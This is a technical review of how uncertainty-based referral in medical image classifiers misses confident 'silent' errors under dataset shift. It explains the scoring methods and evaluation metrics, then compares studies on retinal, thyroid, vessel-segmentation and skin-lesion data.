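# Confident errors that uncertainty-based referral misses under dataset shift

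## How uncertainty-based referral works and what it can miss

Medical image classifiers are programs, today mostly neural networks, that sort images such as mammograms, retinal photographs or tissue slides into categories such as "benign" and "malignant". All of them make mistakes, so a hospital that lets a classifier decide cases by itself needs a way to catch wrong predictions before they affect a patient. One common safeguard is *referral*, also called deferral, in which software computes how uncertain the classifier is about each image and sends the most uncertain cases to a human reader. The classifier decides the rest, and the share of cases it decides is called the *coverage*.

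Referral helps only to the extent that wrong predictions come with high uncertainty. A *silent error* is a wrong prediction made with enough confidence that the system accepts it and no human reader looks at the case. Silent errors occur on any data, but they are a particular concern under *dataset shift*, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as images from another scanner or hospital.

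Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of referral in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They used a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness in people with diabetes, from retinal photographs. When they set aside the 20% of test images with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they set aside 20% at random. Per 100 images, the network therefore makes about 13 errors, and uncertainty-based referral catches about 40% of them, compared with about 20% for random referral. Up to 8 errors remain among the 80 accepted images, even though the test photographs came from the same collection as the training images.

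### The referral pipeline

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, divide referral into two stages, computing a confidence score and comparing it with a threshold. In a skin lesion classifier, for example, the network turns an image $x$ into one raw number per class. The softmax function converts these numbers into positive probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.03 for malignant and 0.97 for benign. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here benign. A scoring function $g$ then computes a confidence value $g(x)$. The system accepts the prediction if $g(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold, and refers the case otherwise. An uncertainty score works the same way, except that high values lead to referral.

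*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines a silent failure as a wrong prediction whose confidence score $g(x)$ is at or above the threshold $\tau$. In use, the system can check only the score, because nobody yet knows the true class.

Developers choose $\tau$ on validation data, which are labelled images held back from training, normally from the same site. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) describe how a developer can fix either the workload ("refer 20% of cases") or the error rate among accepted cases ("at most 5%"). To fix the error rate, they tried an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), which searches for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the probability of exceeding the target error rate below a small, chosen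 value. On CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs in 100 classes, this guarantee held for new images from the same source but began to fail when Jaeger and colleagues corrupted the images.

The threshold stays fixed when it is used at a new hospital, but the relation between confidence and error that justified it may change. The new hospital can measure its coverage on the first day, but somebody has to label a sample of the accepted cases before it can estimate their error rate.

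### Uncertainty scores

The simplest confidence score is the *maximum softmax response* (MSR), the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts:

$$\mathrm{MSR}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

MSR needs one pass through one network, but its ranking can suffer from limited numerical precision. Very high probabilities round to exactly 1, and the system can no longer order the cases that share this value. Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect with a large network on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images. With numbers stored at 16 bits, rounding errors occurred at a rate of 82%, and ranking quality fell clearly.

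Other scores use several predictions for the same image and are meant to separate two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity in the case itself, such as a lesion whose visible features fit both diagnoses, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data could reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the division is a modelling convention. The same variability can count as either type, depending on the type of model and the features it receives.

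Suppose there are $M$ predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for an image, with the average $\bar p$. *Predictive entropy* measures total uncertainty, from both sources together:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_c \bar p(c \mid x) \ln \bar p(c \mid x)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes the entropy runs from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 0.69, when both have probability 0.5. *Mutual information* subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

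$$\mathrm{MI} = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

Subtracting the average leaves the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between the predictions. Researchers use this part as the epistemic score and interpret the average as the aleatoric part.

The several predictions usually come from one of two methods. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step to keep the network from depending on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The same image then passes through the network many times (Jaeger and colleagues used 50 passes), and the results differ slightly because different units are switched off each time. These results can be treated as samples from an approximate posterior, the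 probability distribution over network weights given the training data. Leibig and colleagues used the standard deviation of the sampled disease probabilities as their uncertainty score. For one image, all samples were 1.0 and the standard deviation was 0. For another, the mean was 0.68 and the standard deviation 0.27, and the prediction "diseased" was wrong. Training takes little compute, but every sample stays close to one set of trained weights. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

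A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks of the same design, each trained separately from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method for estimating uncertainty in 2017. Networks with different starting weights tend to reach distinct solutions that each fit the training data, so their predictions can differ more on unfamiliar images than dropout samples do. Ensembles commonly have five members, which require five times the training, storage and computation of a single network. However, Bernhardt and colleagues found that neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout consistently beat plain MSR at catching classification errors on medical images.

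### An example with five ensemble members

The table shows a five-member ensemble's results for three skin lesions. Entropies and mutual information are in nats, and all values were rounded only after the final calculation.

| Lesion | Malignancy probability from the five members | Average | MSR | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
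| B | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

On lesion B, three members confidently predict benign and two confidently predict malignant. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from this disagreement, so mutual information is high. On lesion C, every member gives the two classes equal probability, so mutual information is low. Predictive entropy is almost the same for B and C, so a threshold on it refers both. A threshold on mutual information refers B but accepts C, although the prediction for C is no better than chance. Mutual information alone is therefore a poor referral score for ambiguous cases.

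Lesion A passes every test because its MSR is high, its entropy is low and its mutual information is zero. If lesion A is malignant, the ensemble makes a silent error, and neither a different choice of score nor a larger ensemble with the same outputs would change that. All three scores summarize the predicted probabilities, which are the same ones an ordinary benign lesion would receive. Because the ensemble members learned from the same images, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

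For two classes, predictive entropy always falls as the MSR of the averaged prediction rises, so both scores put cases in the same order. An entropy threshold of 0.5 nats refers lesions with an average malignancy probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. To refer lesion A, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to 0.13 nats and refer every lesion on which the ensemble is at most 97% confident. Lowering the threshold would not work with mutual information, because lesion A's score is already zero, the minimum.

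### Measuring how well referral works

Two error rates are easy to confuse. Suppose a system accepts 800 of 1,000 cases, a coverage of 80%, and makes 40 silent errors. The *selective risk* is the error rate among accepted cases, 40 out of 800, or 5%. It is the chance that a prediction the system has already accepted is wrong. Traub and colleagues contrast it with the *generalized risk*, which counts silent errors against all cases, 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. This is the chance of a silent error for a patient whose image the system has not yet processed.

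Both numbers depend on one threshold. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). They sort the cases from highest to lowest confidence, accept only the top case, then the top two, and so on, and compute the error rate among the accepted cases each time. The AURC is the average of these error rates, and lower is better. The *failure AUROC* measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

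Consider ten cases with two errors, an accuracy of 80%. Suppose one error has the highest confidence of all and the other has the lowest. The error rates are then 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9, and finally 2/10. Their average, the AURC, is 0.303. If the errors have the two lowest confidences instead, the first eight error rates are zero, the last two are 1/9 and 2/10, and the AURC is 0.031. The failure AUROC is 0.5 in the first arrangement and 1 in the second. A hospital that refers the two least confident cases catches one error of two in the first arrangement and both in the second. (Software that interpolates between the points of the curve gives different AURC values for so few cases.)

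The single confident error accounts for almost all of the 0.303. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) contains a formula that makes this weighting explicit:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\bigl(1 - G(s)\bigr)\cdot \ell\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $G(s)$ is the share of cases with confidence no higher than $s$. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of about 0.7. The weight rises to about 4.6 at the edge of the most confident 1% and keeps growing towards the top.

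Traub and colleagues consider this weighting excessive and propose averaging the generalized risk instead, a metric they call AUGRC. In the ten-case example, an error at the top of the ranking counts 29 times as much as one at the bottom under AURC and 10 times as much under AUGRC. The choice of metric substantially changed the order of the scoring methods on five of their six datasets. Some extra weight on confident mistakes seems reasonable for a study of silent errors, but on a small test set one mislabelled image at the top of the ranking can decide an AURC comparison.

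Researchers also disagree about whether the metric should reflect accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer failure AUROC because an ensemble can have a better risk-coverage curve merely by making fewer errors. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because fewer errors also mean fewer silent errors, and because a method that adds easily detected mistakes can raise its failure AUROC while making the classifier worse. The two metrics measure different things, so a comparison that reports only one is hard to interpret.

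### Calibration does not ensure good ranking

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins of predictions with similar confidence. An ECE of 0 is ideal.

Referral depends on how confidence values rank the cases, so a poorly calibrated model can refer the same cases as a well-calibrated one if its threshold is adjusted. Bernhardt and colleagues show this with a simulation of 10,000 cases, each with its own probability $P$ of a correct prediction, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two models predict identical labels, but Model 1 reports $P$ as its confidence and Model 2 reports $0.9 + 0.1P$, which never falls below 0.9. The ECE is 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for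 Model 2, yet the failure AUROC is 0.82 for both because they rank the cases in the same order. A threshold of 0.5 on Model 1 refers the same cases as a threshold of 0.95 on Model 2. The poor calibration causes a problem only if someone applies the 0.5 threshold to Model 2, which would then refer no cases.

A classifier that is right on 80% of cases and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every one is perfectly calibrated. But its errors and correct predictions all have the same score, so referring cases by confidence would do no better than referring them at random.

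Calibration does help a hospital judge how many errors it is accepting. If the ensemble in the lesion example is calibrated, 30 of every 1,000 lesions with a malignancy probability of 0.03 are malignant. The system accepts all 30, but the developers could know this rate when they set the threshold. That rate holds for the kind of data on which they checked it. At another hospital, 300 of 1,000 lesions with the same score might be malignant, and the scores would look no different. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly note that adjusting the probabilities after training improves calibration on familiar data, but the adjusted model can still be confidently wrong under shift.

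### Kinds of dataset shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify shifts by what changes between the training site and the place of use. They distinguish the image from the patient's real anatomy, which the image records imperfectly. *Acquisition shift* means that the same anatomy produces a different image because the scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol differs. *Population shift* means that the patients differ, for instance in age, sex, ethnicity or habits. *Prevalence shift* is a change in the share of patients who have the disease. They also include *annotation shift*, where another site labels the same image differently. Annotation shift complicates any count of silent errors because it changes the standard for what is an error.

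Several kinds of dataset shift usually occur together. In one example, a team trains a prostate cancer model on images of mostly younger men from a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, then deploys it on conventional 1.5-tesla scanners. Both the image quality and the typical prostate have changed. Such differences can be large. In the breast-imaging data from *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, masses were malignant in 36 of 78 test cases from Duke, 27 of 103 cases from Emory and 447 of 449 cases from a third dataset, iCAD. The Emory patients were also younger than those at Duke, and the iCAD patients were older.

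A change in prevalence alone can make confident predictions wrong without making the classifier less confident. Take a classifier that is calibrated at the Duke prevalence and gives a mass a malignancy probability of 0.03. If benign and malignant masses look the same everywhere and only their proportions change, then by Bayes' rule the probability for that mass is about 0.89 under the iCAD proportions, but the classifier still outputs 0.03. The iCAD proportions are far from those of any ordinary clinic, but a smaller increase in prevalence would also make the classifier's output too low. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct for this kind of shift.

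Unseen forms of disease are harder to correct for. Castro and colleagues call it *manifestation shift* when a known disease appears differently in the anatomy. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish unseen variants of a known category, which the classifier can still label correctly, from new categories, which it cannot. If a lesion's disease is not among the classifier's classes, every possible prediction is wrong, so only referral can avoid an error.

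*Image corruption* covers noise, blur and similar damage to the image. Jaeger and colleagues tested 15 types of corruption at five levels of intensity on everyday photographs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts in medical images towards only adequate quality, towards insufficient quality, and towards patients with additional diseases. Performance dropped considerably under both the quality and disease shifts. Hospitals may not routinely record image quality or additional diseases, so such shifts can go unnoticed unless someone tests the incoming images for them directly.

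## Confident errors found on data from new sources

Most evidence on silent errors comes from retrospective tests. Researchers train a classifier on images from one source, run it on labelled images from another and count the errors that a referral rule would have accepted.

The tests report different quantities, such as missed patients, error rates among accepted cases or areas under curves. Many of these convert to one measure, the *share of errors caught*, which is the number of errors among referred cases divided by the number of all errors. When a study gives only error rates, the share follows from

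$$\text{share caught} = 1 - \text{coverage} \times \frac{\text{error rate among accepted cases}}{\text{error rate among all cases}}$$

The baseline is again random referral, which catches about 20% of the errors when it refers 20% of the cases and leaves the error rate among accepted cases unchanged. If an uncertainty score catches fewer errors than that at the same referral rate, the hospital would find more by referring cases at random.

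### A retinal classifier moved to a second dataset

The clearest failure concerns diabetic retinopathy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) trained classifiers to detect "referable" disease, the clinical term for retinopathy serious enough to need an eye specialist. (This is unrelated to the referral of uncertain cases.) RETFound is a large network pretrained on retinal images that turns each photograph into 1,024 numbers. Mardhani froze RETFound's weights and trained only a small final layer, called a head, on these numbers.

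One of the heads was *distance-aware*, meaning its uncertainty should grow as an image's 1,024 numbers get further from those of the training images. This would be useful on data from a new source. Mardhani trained this head on APTOS 2019, a public dataset of retinal photographs. On 366 held-back APTOS images it made 33 errors, of which 3 were missed cases of referable disease and 30 were false alarms. Referring the 20% of images with the highest predictive entropy caught all 3 missed cases and 58% of all errors.

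Mardhani then applied the same head, unchanged, to 1,878 images from DDR, a second public dataset. The head missed 616 of the 844 images with referable disease. Referring the 20% of images with the highest entropy caught 97 of these misses (16%) and left 519 among the accepted images. Random referral would have caught about 123, with a standard deviation of about 8.

The table compares this result with other scores and with a Bayesian head that Mardhani trained on DDR itself. Each row shows the result of referring about 20% of the images.

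| Training data | Test data | Score | Misses before referral | Misses accepted | Misses caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | APTOS | Entropy | 3 | 0 | 100% | 58% |
| APTOS | DDR | Entropy | 616 | 519 | 16% | 23% |
| APTOS | DDR | Variance | 616 | 478 | 22% | 19% |
| DDR | DDR | Entropy | 129 | 72 | 44% | 39% |
| DDR | DDR | Mutual information | 129 | 83 | 36% | 30% |

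Mardhani's sensitivity and specificity figures show that entropy-based referral took only 14% of the DDR images that the APTOS-trained head labelled as free of referable disease, compared with 45% of those it labelled as diseased. The head labelled 1,513 images as disease-free, 616 of them wrongly, and 365 as diseased. Entropy also had little to do with correctness among the images labelled disease-free, since misses made up 41% of the whole group and 46% of the referred images.

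Referral by variance caught slightly more misses than random referral would have, but only 4 of the 137 false alarms, so the error rate among accepted images rose from 40.1% to 40.7%. Lowering the head's cut-off for predicting disease to 0.01 reduced the misses to 10, but the head then labelled 1,018 of the 1,034 images without referable disease as diseased.

The head in this single-author preprint is a simplified version of SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). Full SNGP also constrains the network that produces the features. Mardhani changed only the last layer, and so warns against generalizing the result to SNGP as a whole.

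The drop is large enough to suggest a technical fault. On DDR, the APTOS-trained head had an AUC of 0.58, where AUC is the probability that a diseased image gets a higher disease score than a healthy one and 0.5 is chance. Heads trained on DDR reached about 0.87 with features from the same frozen network, so the features contain the necessary information. A preprocessing mismatch is one possible fault, but the paper lists the same RETFound weights, resizing and 224 × 224 crop for both datasets. More importantly, Mardhani did not report how an ordinary softmax head trained on APTOS performs on DDR, so the failure could be specific to the distance-aware head or common to any head trained on APTOS. Comparing it with the DDR-trained heads doesn't settle this, because they differ from it in type as well as in training data.

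### Thyroid ultrasound at a new source

A deep ensemble also lost most of its ability to pick out errors in a study of thyroid nodules, lumps in the thyroid gland. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks on TN5000, a set of 5,000 ultrasound images. Their referral policy first sends every image with high mutual information to a radiologist. For the rest, it recommends a biopsy if the malignancy probability is high, suggests no biopsy if it is low, and refers the image to a radiologist if it is intermediate.

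In cross-validation on TN5000, the main policy referred 31% of the images. It made 162 errors on the rest, suggesting no biopsy for 14 malignant nodules and recommending one for 148 benign nodules. Without referral, and with a cut-off of 0.5, the ensembles would have made 559 errors on all 5,000 images, so the policy caught 71% of them.

Sadib and colleagues then trained a final ensemble on TN5000, fixed all its settings and applied it to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K. At the 0.5 cut-off, the ensemble made 204 errors, an accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 88.8% on TN5000. The same policy now referred 63% of the images but caught only 59% of the errors, about as many as random referral would. Of the decisions on the 227 images it accepted, 37% were wrong, compared with 33% if no images had been referred.

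The policy that Sadib and colleagues had chosen beforehand for this test was stricter. It referred 84% of the images, which saves little work, and caught 89% of the errors, slightly more than random referral at the same rate would catch. Of the 100 decisions it made without referral, 22 were wrong.

Mutual information was generally higher on the new data. The stricter policy's threshold was meant to let through half of the images on TN5000, but only 20.5% of the TN3K images passed it. The ensemble's disagreement therefore indicated that the dataset as a whole was unfamiliar, although the policy based on it was poor at identifying the individual images that the ensemble got wrong. A hospital needs to identify those images for referral, but detecting an unfamiliar dataset would be enough for an alarm that stops the system.

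The accepted errors were less dangerous than those in the retinal study because all of them were unnecessary biopsy recommendations. No malignant nodule received a "no biopsy" suggestion, but the system made that suggestion for only 6 of the 614 images, far too few to show that such suggestions are safe.

Several differences between the datasets could explain the failure. Malignant nodules make up 71% of TN5000 but 38% of TN3K, and the ensemble predicted malignancy for 58% of the TN3K images. This overprediction is consistent with the change in prevalence, which a hospital could partly correct for. Sadib and colleagues also cropped the TN5000 images with rectangular boxes but the TN3K images with outlines of the nodules, and they could not separate the effect of this difference from the others. The 71% result on TN5000 may also be too optimistic, because the dataset has no patient identifiers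 and images of the same patient could appear in both training and test data.

The choice of uncertainty score may also have contributed. On TN5000, maximum softmax response ranked errors better than mutual information, with an AURC of 0.031 versus 0.045. Sadib and colleagues had chosen mutual information in advance to study disagreement, and they used it for the TN3K policies.

### Vessel segmentation, where the ranking held

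*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a study of retinal blood vessels. Its network labels every pixel of a retinal photograph as vessel or background. Each pixel is a separate case, so the system can refer some pixels of an image and accept the rest. Maganti trained the network on DRIVE, a dataset of 40 photographs, and tested it without adjustment on STARE (20 photographs) and CHASE_DB1 (28 photographs of children's retinas), which differ from DRIVE in camera and resolution.

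The Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true vessels and is 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.791 on DRIVE to about 0.727 on both STARE and CHASE_DB1. The failure AUROC hardly changed, from 0.850 on DRIVE to 0.846 on STARE and 0.835 on CHASE_DB1. On these two datasets, wrong pixels were still more uncertain than correct ones about 84% of the time, so a new camera and a new population do not always destroy the link between uncertainty and error. Maganti concludes that the uncertainty signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data, where referral matters most.

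The results don't fully support that conclusion. The failure AUROC was slightly lower on both new datasets, and Maganti gives no referral results for them, so the number of accepted errors is unknown. The baseline is also unstable. For Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes on DRIVE, Maganti reports a failure AUROC of 0.722 in one experiment and 0.838 in another, a gap much larger than the drop of at most 0.015 between datasets.

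It probably helped that most of the errors lie at vessel edges and at the tips of thin vessels. Pixels there are hard to label in any photograph, so a network is likely to be unsure about them whichever camera took the image. A classifier that gives one label to a whole image has no comparable zone where its errors collect.

Maganti's own test with artificial noise and blur gave worse results. The referral rule sends the most uncertain 25% of pixels in each image to a human. Maganti reports how much this lowers the error rate among the accepted pixels, and the share of errors caught can be calculated from that. On clean images, the rule caught 59% of errors. With slight noise and blur, the Dice score fell from 0.764 to 0.517, and the rule caught only 31% of errors, not far above the 25% that random referral would catch. With strong noise, strong blur and reduced resolution, it caught 44%.

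The best combination in the study did better on clean images. It used *test-time augmentation*, which runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of the same image and uses the variance between the results as the uncertainty score. Referring the 25% of pixels with the highest scores caught 85% of the errors.

Maganti also proposes a rule that multiplies uncertainty by one minus the confidence of the prediction, so that pixels with probabilities near 0.5 go to a human first. Referring 12% of the pixels this way caught about 60% of the errors. The rule gives low priority to confident predictions, including confident errors. Maganti calls confident misses of thin vessels the most important failure to explain to clinicians, because no rule based on uncertainty can detect them.

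### Further tests on new devices and hospitals

In *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier for 11 retinal conditions on images from other devices. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces cross-sectional scans of the retina. Accuracy was 88.75% on all images and 92.73% after an uncertainty threshold removed the doubtful ones. About 7% of the accepted images were still misclassified, compared with 11% of all images. The threshold would have caught 42% of the errors if it referred 10% of the images, and 48% if it referred 20%. In either case, uncertainty remained clearly better than random referral on the new devices.

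Another favourable result comes from pathology. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) describes models trained on lymph-node slides from one CAMELYON cohort and tested on the other. The ensemble's predictive entropy still separated correct from incorrect predictions, but a single model's uncertainty was not always enough to do so. This is weaker evidence than a count of accepted errors, because some errors can have very low entropy even when correct and incorrect predictions differ clearly on average.

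By contrast, *AdaSwitch3D*, a system for outlining breast tumours on MRI scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, often failed to refer severe failures. It refers cases based on disagreement between two models and the confidence of a third component, the router. It missed these failures because the two models agreed and the router was confident. The study reports this as a negative result, with no improvement expected from further tuning of the same rule, and recommends predicting segmentation failure directly.

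A change of device can also harm a classifier's decisions more than its ranking of diagnoses. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the classifier still ranked melanomas above other lesions fairly well on an external dataset, with an AUROC of 0.863. But its F1 score for melanoma, which combines missed melanomas and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier, was only 27%. After the classifier's confidence was adjusted on the original data, its expected calibration error was 3.4% on that data and 11.6% on the external data. The mix of diagnoses also differed between the datasets, so the device is only one possible cause.

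### Skin lesions that mislead every method

Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, looked more closely at which errors referral misses. They pooled 92,092 skin images from 18 sources and trained classifiers to separate malignant from non-malignant lesions. The classifiers shared a network design but estimated uncertainty with five methods: Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, DropConnect (which switches off individual weights instead of whole units), Flipout (which draws the weights from learned distributions), and DUQ (which measures how far an image lies from the typical features of each class).

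The ensemble had an error rate of 7.4% on the 5,920 test images. Referring the 20% with the highest entropy caught 73% of the errors and reduced the rate among accepted images to 2.5%, or about 120 errors in roughly 4,700 images.

For each method, Koole and colleagues measured an image's difficulty by counting how many of the other four methods misclassified it. Average entropy rose with this count at first, so images that several methods misclassified were more likely to go to a human. But entropy fell and overconfidence peaked on images that all four other methods misclassified, so the methods were confidently wrong on the same images. Koole and colleagues conclude that entropy identifies ambiguous images but misses misleading ones, and that no choice of threshold fixes this.

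Switching between the five methods would not help much, because they largely agreed on which images were uncertain. The rank correlations between their entropies ranged from 0.54 to 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. All five used the same network design and training images, so they may have shared weaknesses. The fall in entropy is an average over a group, so some of the misleading images would still go to a human.

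Results on a separate set of images support the part of the conclusion about ambiguous cases. The researchers had set aside 3,289 images that the original sources labelled as neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. The ensemble's average entropy was 0.39 on these images and 0.16 on the test set, and the other methods also gave higher values on the set-aside images.

Uncertainty was also appropriately high for images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital, which had the lowest accuracy of any source for every method (72% for the ensemble) and the highest average entropy. However, part of this uncertainty apparently came from the background instead of the lesion. These images have a white background, whereas the other sources use black. When Koole and colleagues replaced white with black in 16 of them, the entropy of the malignancy prediction fell for all five methods. This evidence is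 weak because only 16 images were edited and the edit also changes the contrast around the lesion.

More worryingly, Koole and colleagues also noticed that non-malignant lesions with very low entropy almost always had a measurement marker beside them, placed by a clinician. They saw this pattern by eye and did not quantify it. The classifier seems to associate the marker with benign lesions, although clinicians tend to measure lesions that concern them. A malignant lesion with a marker could therefore receive a confident benign prediction. The section on shortcut features explains how such cues produce confident errors.

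The test set contained almost no malignant lesions on the darkest of six skin types and only three to six on each of the next two. Entropy was lower on darker skin, which Koole and colleagues attribute to this scarcity. A referral rule based on entropy would therefore send fewer images of darker skin to a human, and the data cannot show whether it would miss cancers as a result.

All of these results are in-distribution, because the test images came from the same pool of sources as the training images. The 73% is therefore not an estimate for hospitals whose images the classifier wasn't trained on.

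### Comparison with random referral

The table lists the results that can be compared. If cases were referred at random, the percentage of errors caught would equal the percentage of cases referred.

| Study | Test data | Cases referred | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koole and colleagues | Same sources as training | 20% | 73% |
| Mardhani | Same dataset (APTOS) | 20% | 58% |
| Mardhani | New dataset (DDR), by entropy | 20% | 23% |
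| Sadib and colleagues | Same dataset (TN5000) | 31% | 71% |
| Sadib and colleagues | New dataset (TN3K), same policy | 63% | 59% |
| Sadib and colleagues | New dataset (TN3K), stricter policy | 84% | 89% |
| Maganti | Same dataset (DRIVE) | 25% of pixels | 59% |
| Maganti | Slight noise and blur | 25% of pixels | 31% |
| Maganti | Strong noise and blur | 25% of pixels | 44% |

On familiar data, referral caught between two and four times as many errors as random referral would. In the retinal and thyroid studies this advantage almost disappeared on the new dataset, and nothing in the internal results predicted the loss. (The rows with high referral rates leave less room for an advantage, since even a perfect score cannot catch more than 100%.)

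In both failures, the classifier predicted one class too often on the new data, and the accepted errors were concentrated in that class. The retinal head labelled 81% of the DDR images as free of referable disease, although only 55% were, and 90% of its accepted errors were missed disease. The thyroid ensemble predicted malignancy too often, and all of its accepted errors were false alarms. Whether silent errors delay treatment or cause unnecessary procedures may therefore depend on which class the classifier predicts too often on the new data.

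By contrast, uncertainty stayed informative on new data in the OCT, pathology and vessel results. This may be because those models still worked reasonably well. The OCT classifier was right on 89% of the new images, whereas the retinal head was right on 60% and the thyroid ensemble on 67%. The type of error may also matter, since uncertainty can find an unclear vessel edge on any photograph but not an image that misleads every model. Accuracy alone does not explain when uncertainty stays informative, because Maganti's referral rule caught more errors under strong corruption than under slight corruption, even though the segmentation was far worse.

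## Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles compared with softmax confidence

The failures described in the previous section involved predictive entropy, variance and an ensemble's mutual information, so none of these scores is a reliable safeguard by itself. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles require more computation than the maximum softmax response (MSR), which is justified only if they leave fewer errors among the accepted cases.

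Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles could reduce the number of confident errors that referral misses in two ways. Averaging several predictions may correct some of the classifier's errors. It may also lower the classifier's confidence in the remaining errors, so that referral catches more of them. Many comparisons combine the two effects in one number.

### Early evidence for dropout and ensembles

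Leibig and colleagues' dropout score gave clearly higher accuracy on the accepted retinal photographs than random referral did, but this alone doesn't show that dropout beats MSR. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) turned the same task into an open benchmark. Until then, researchers had compared Bayesian methods mainly on the small UCI datasets, which favoured methods unsuited to large networks.

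The best-known evidence for ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Ten-member ensembles had the highest accuracy on the distorted images, and the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) when the distortion was strong. Five members were enough for most of the gain. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's larger size does not explain its advantage.

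Besides accuracy and ECE, Ovadia and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a low probability for the true class, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. None of the four measures tests referral directly. The closest test in the study is a plot of accuracy among predictions above a given confidence, where ensembles and dropout were more accurate than a single network at high confidence.

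Even that plot can make a method look better for the wrong reason. When ensemble members disagree, their average is less confident, so fewer images pass a fixed threshold such as 0.9, and those that pass are probably easier. A hospital with a fixed number of human readers needs to know which method leaves fewer errors when each refers the same share of cases.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers of handwritten digits on a dataset with no digits in it. Most methods made high-confidence predictions, all of which were necessarily wrong.

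### Six medical datasets without a consistent winner

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine referral scores on six medical datasets and found that none consistently beat MSR at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. They used 10 passes for dropout, and more passes brought no notable improvement. Each ensemble had three members.

The table shows how well the classifiers performed before any referral. The values are accuracies in percent, except in the last two rows, which give the AUC for detecting disease.

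| Dataset | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on abdominal CT (OrganAMNIST) | 90.2 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 83.8 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Kidney cells (TissueMNIST) | 66.3 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Breast ultrasound (BUSI) | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (RSNA) | 87.1 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (EyePACS) | 89.9 | 89.9 | 91.8 |

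Ensembles improved classification on every dataset, although the gain on breast ultrasound was far smaller than the variation between training runs. Dropout made almost no difference. Neither method consistently improved the failure AUROC or the share of errors that go undetected when the system also refers 20% of the correct predictions. This share remained very high on most datasets for every score. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs and reached the same conclusion.

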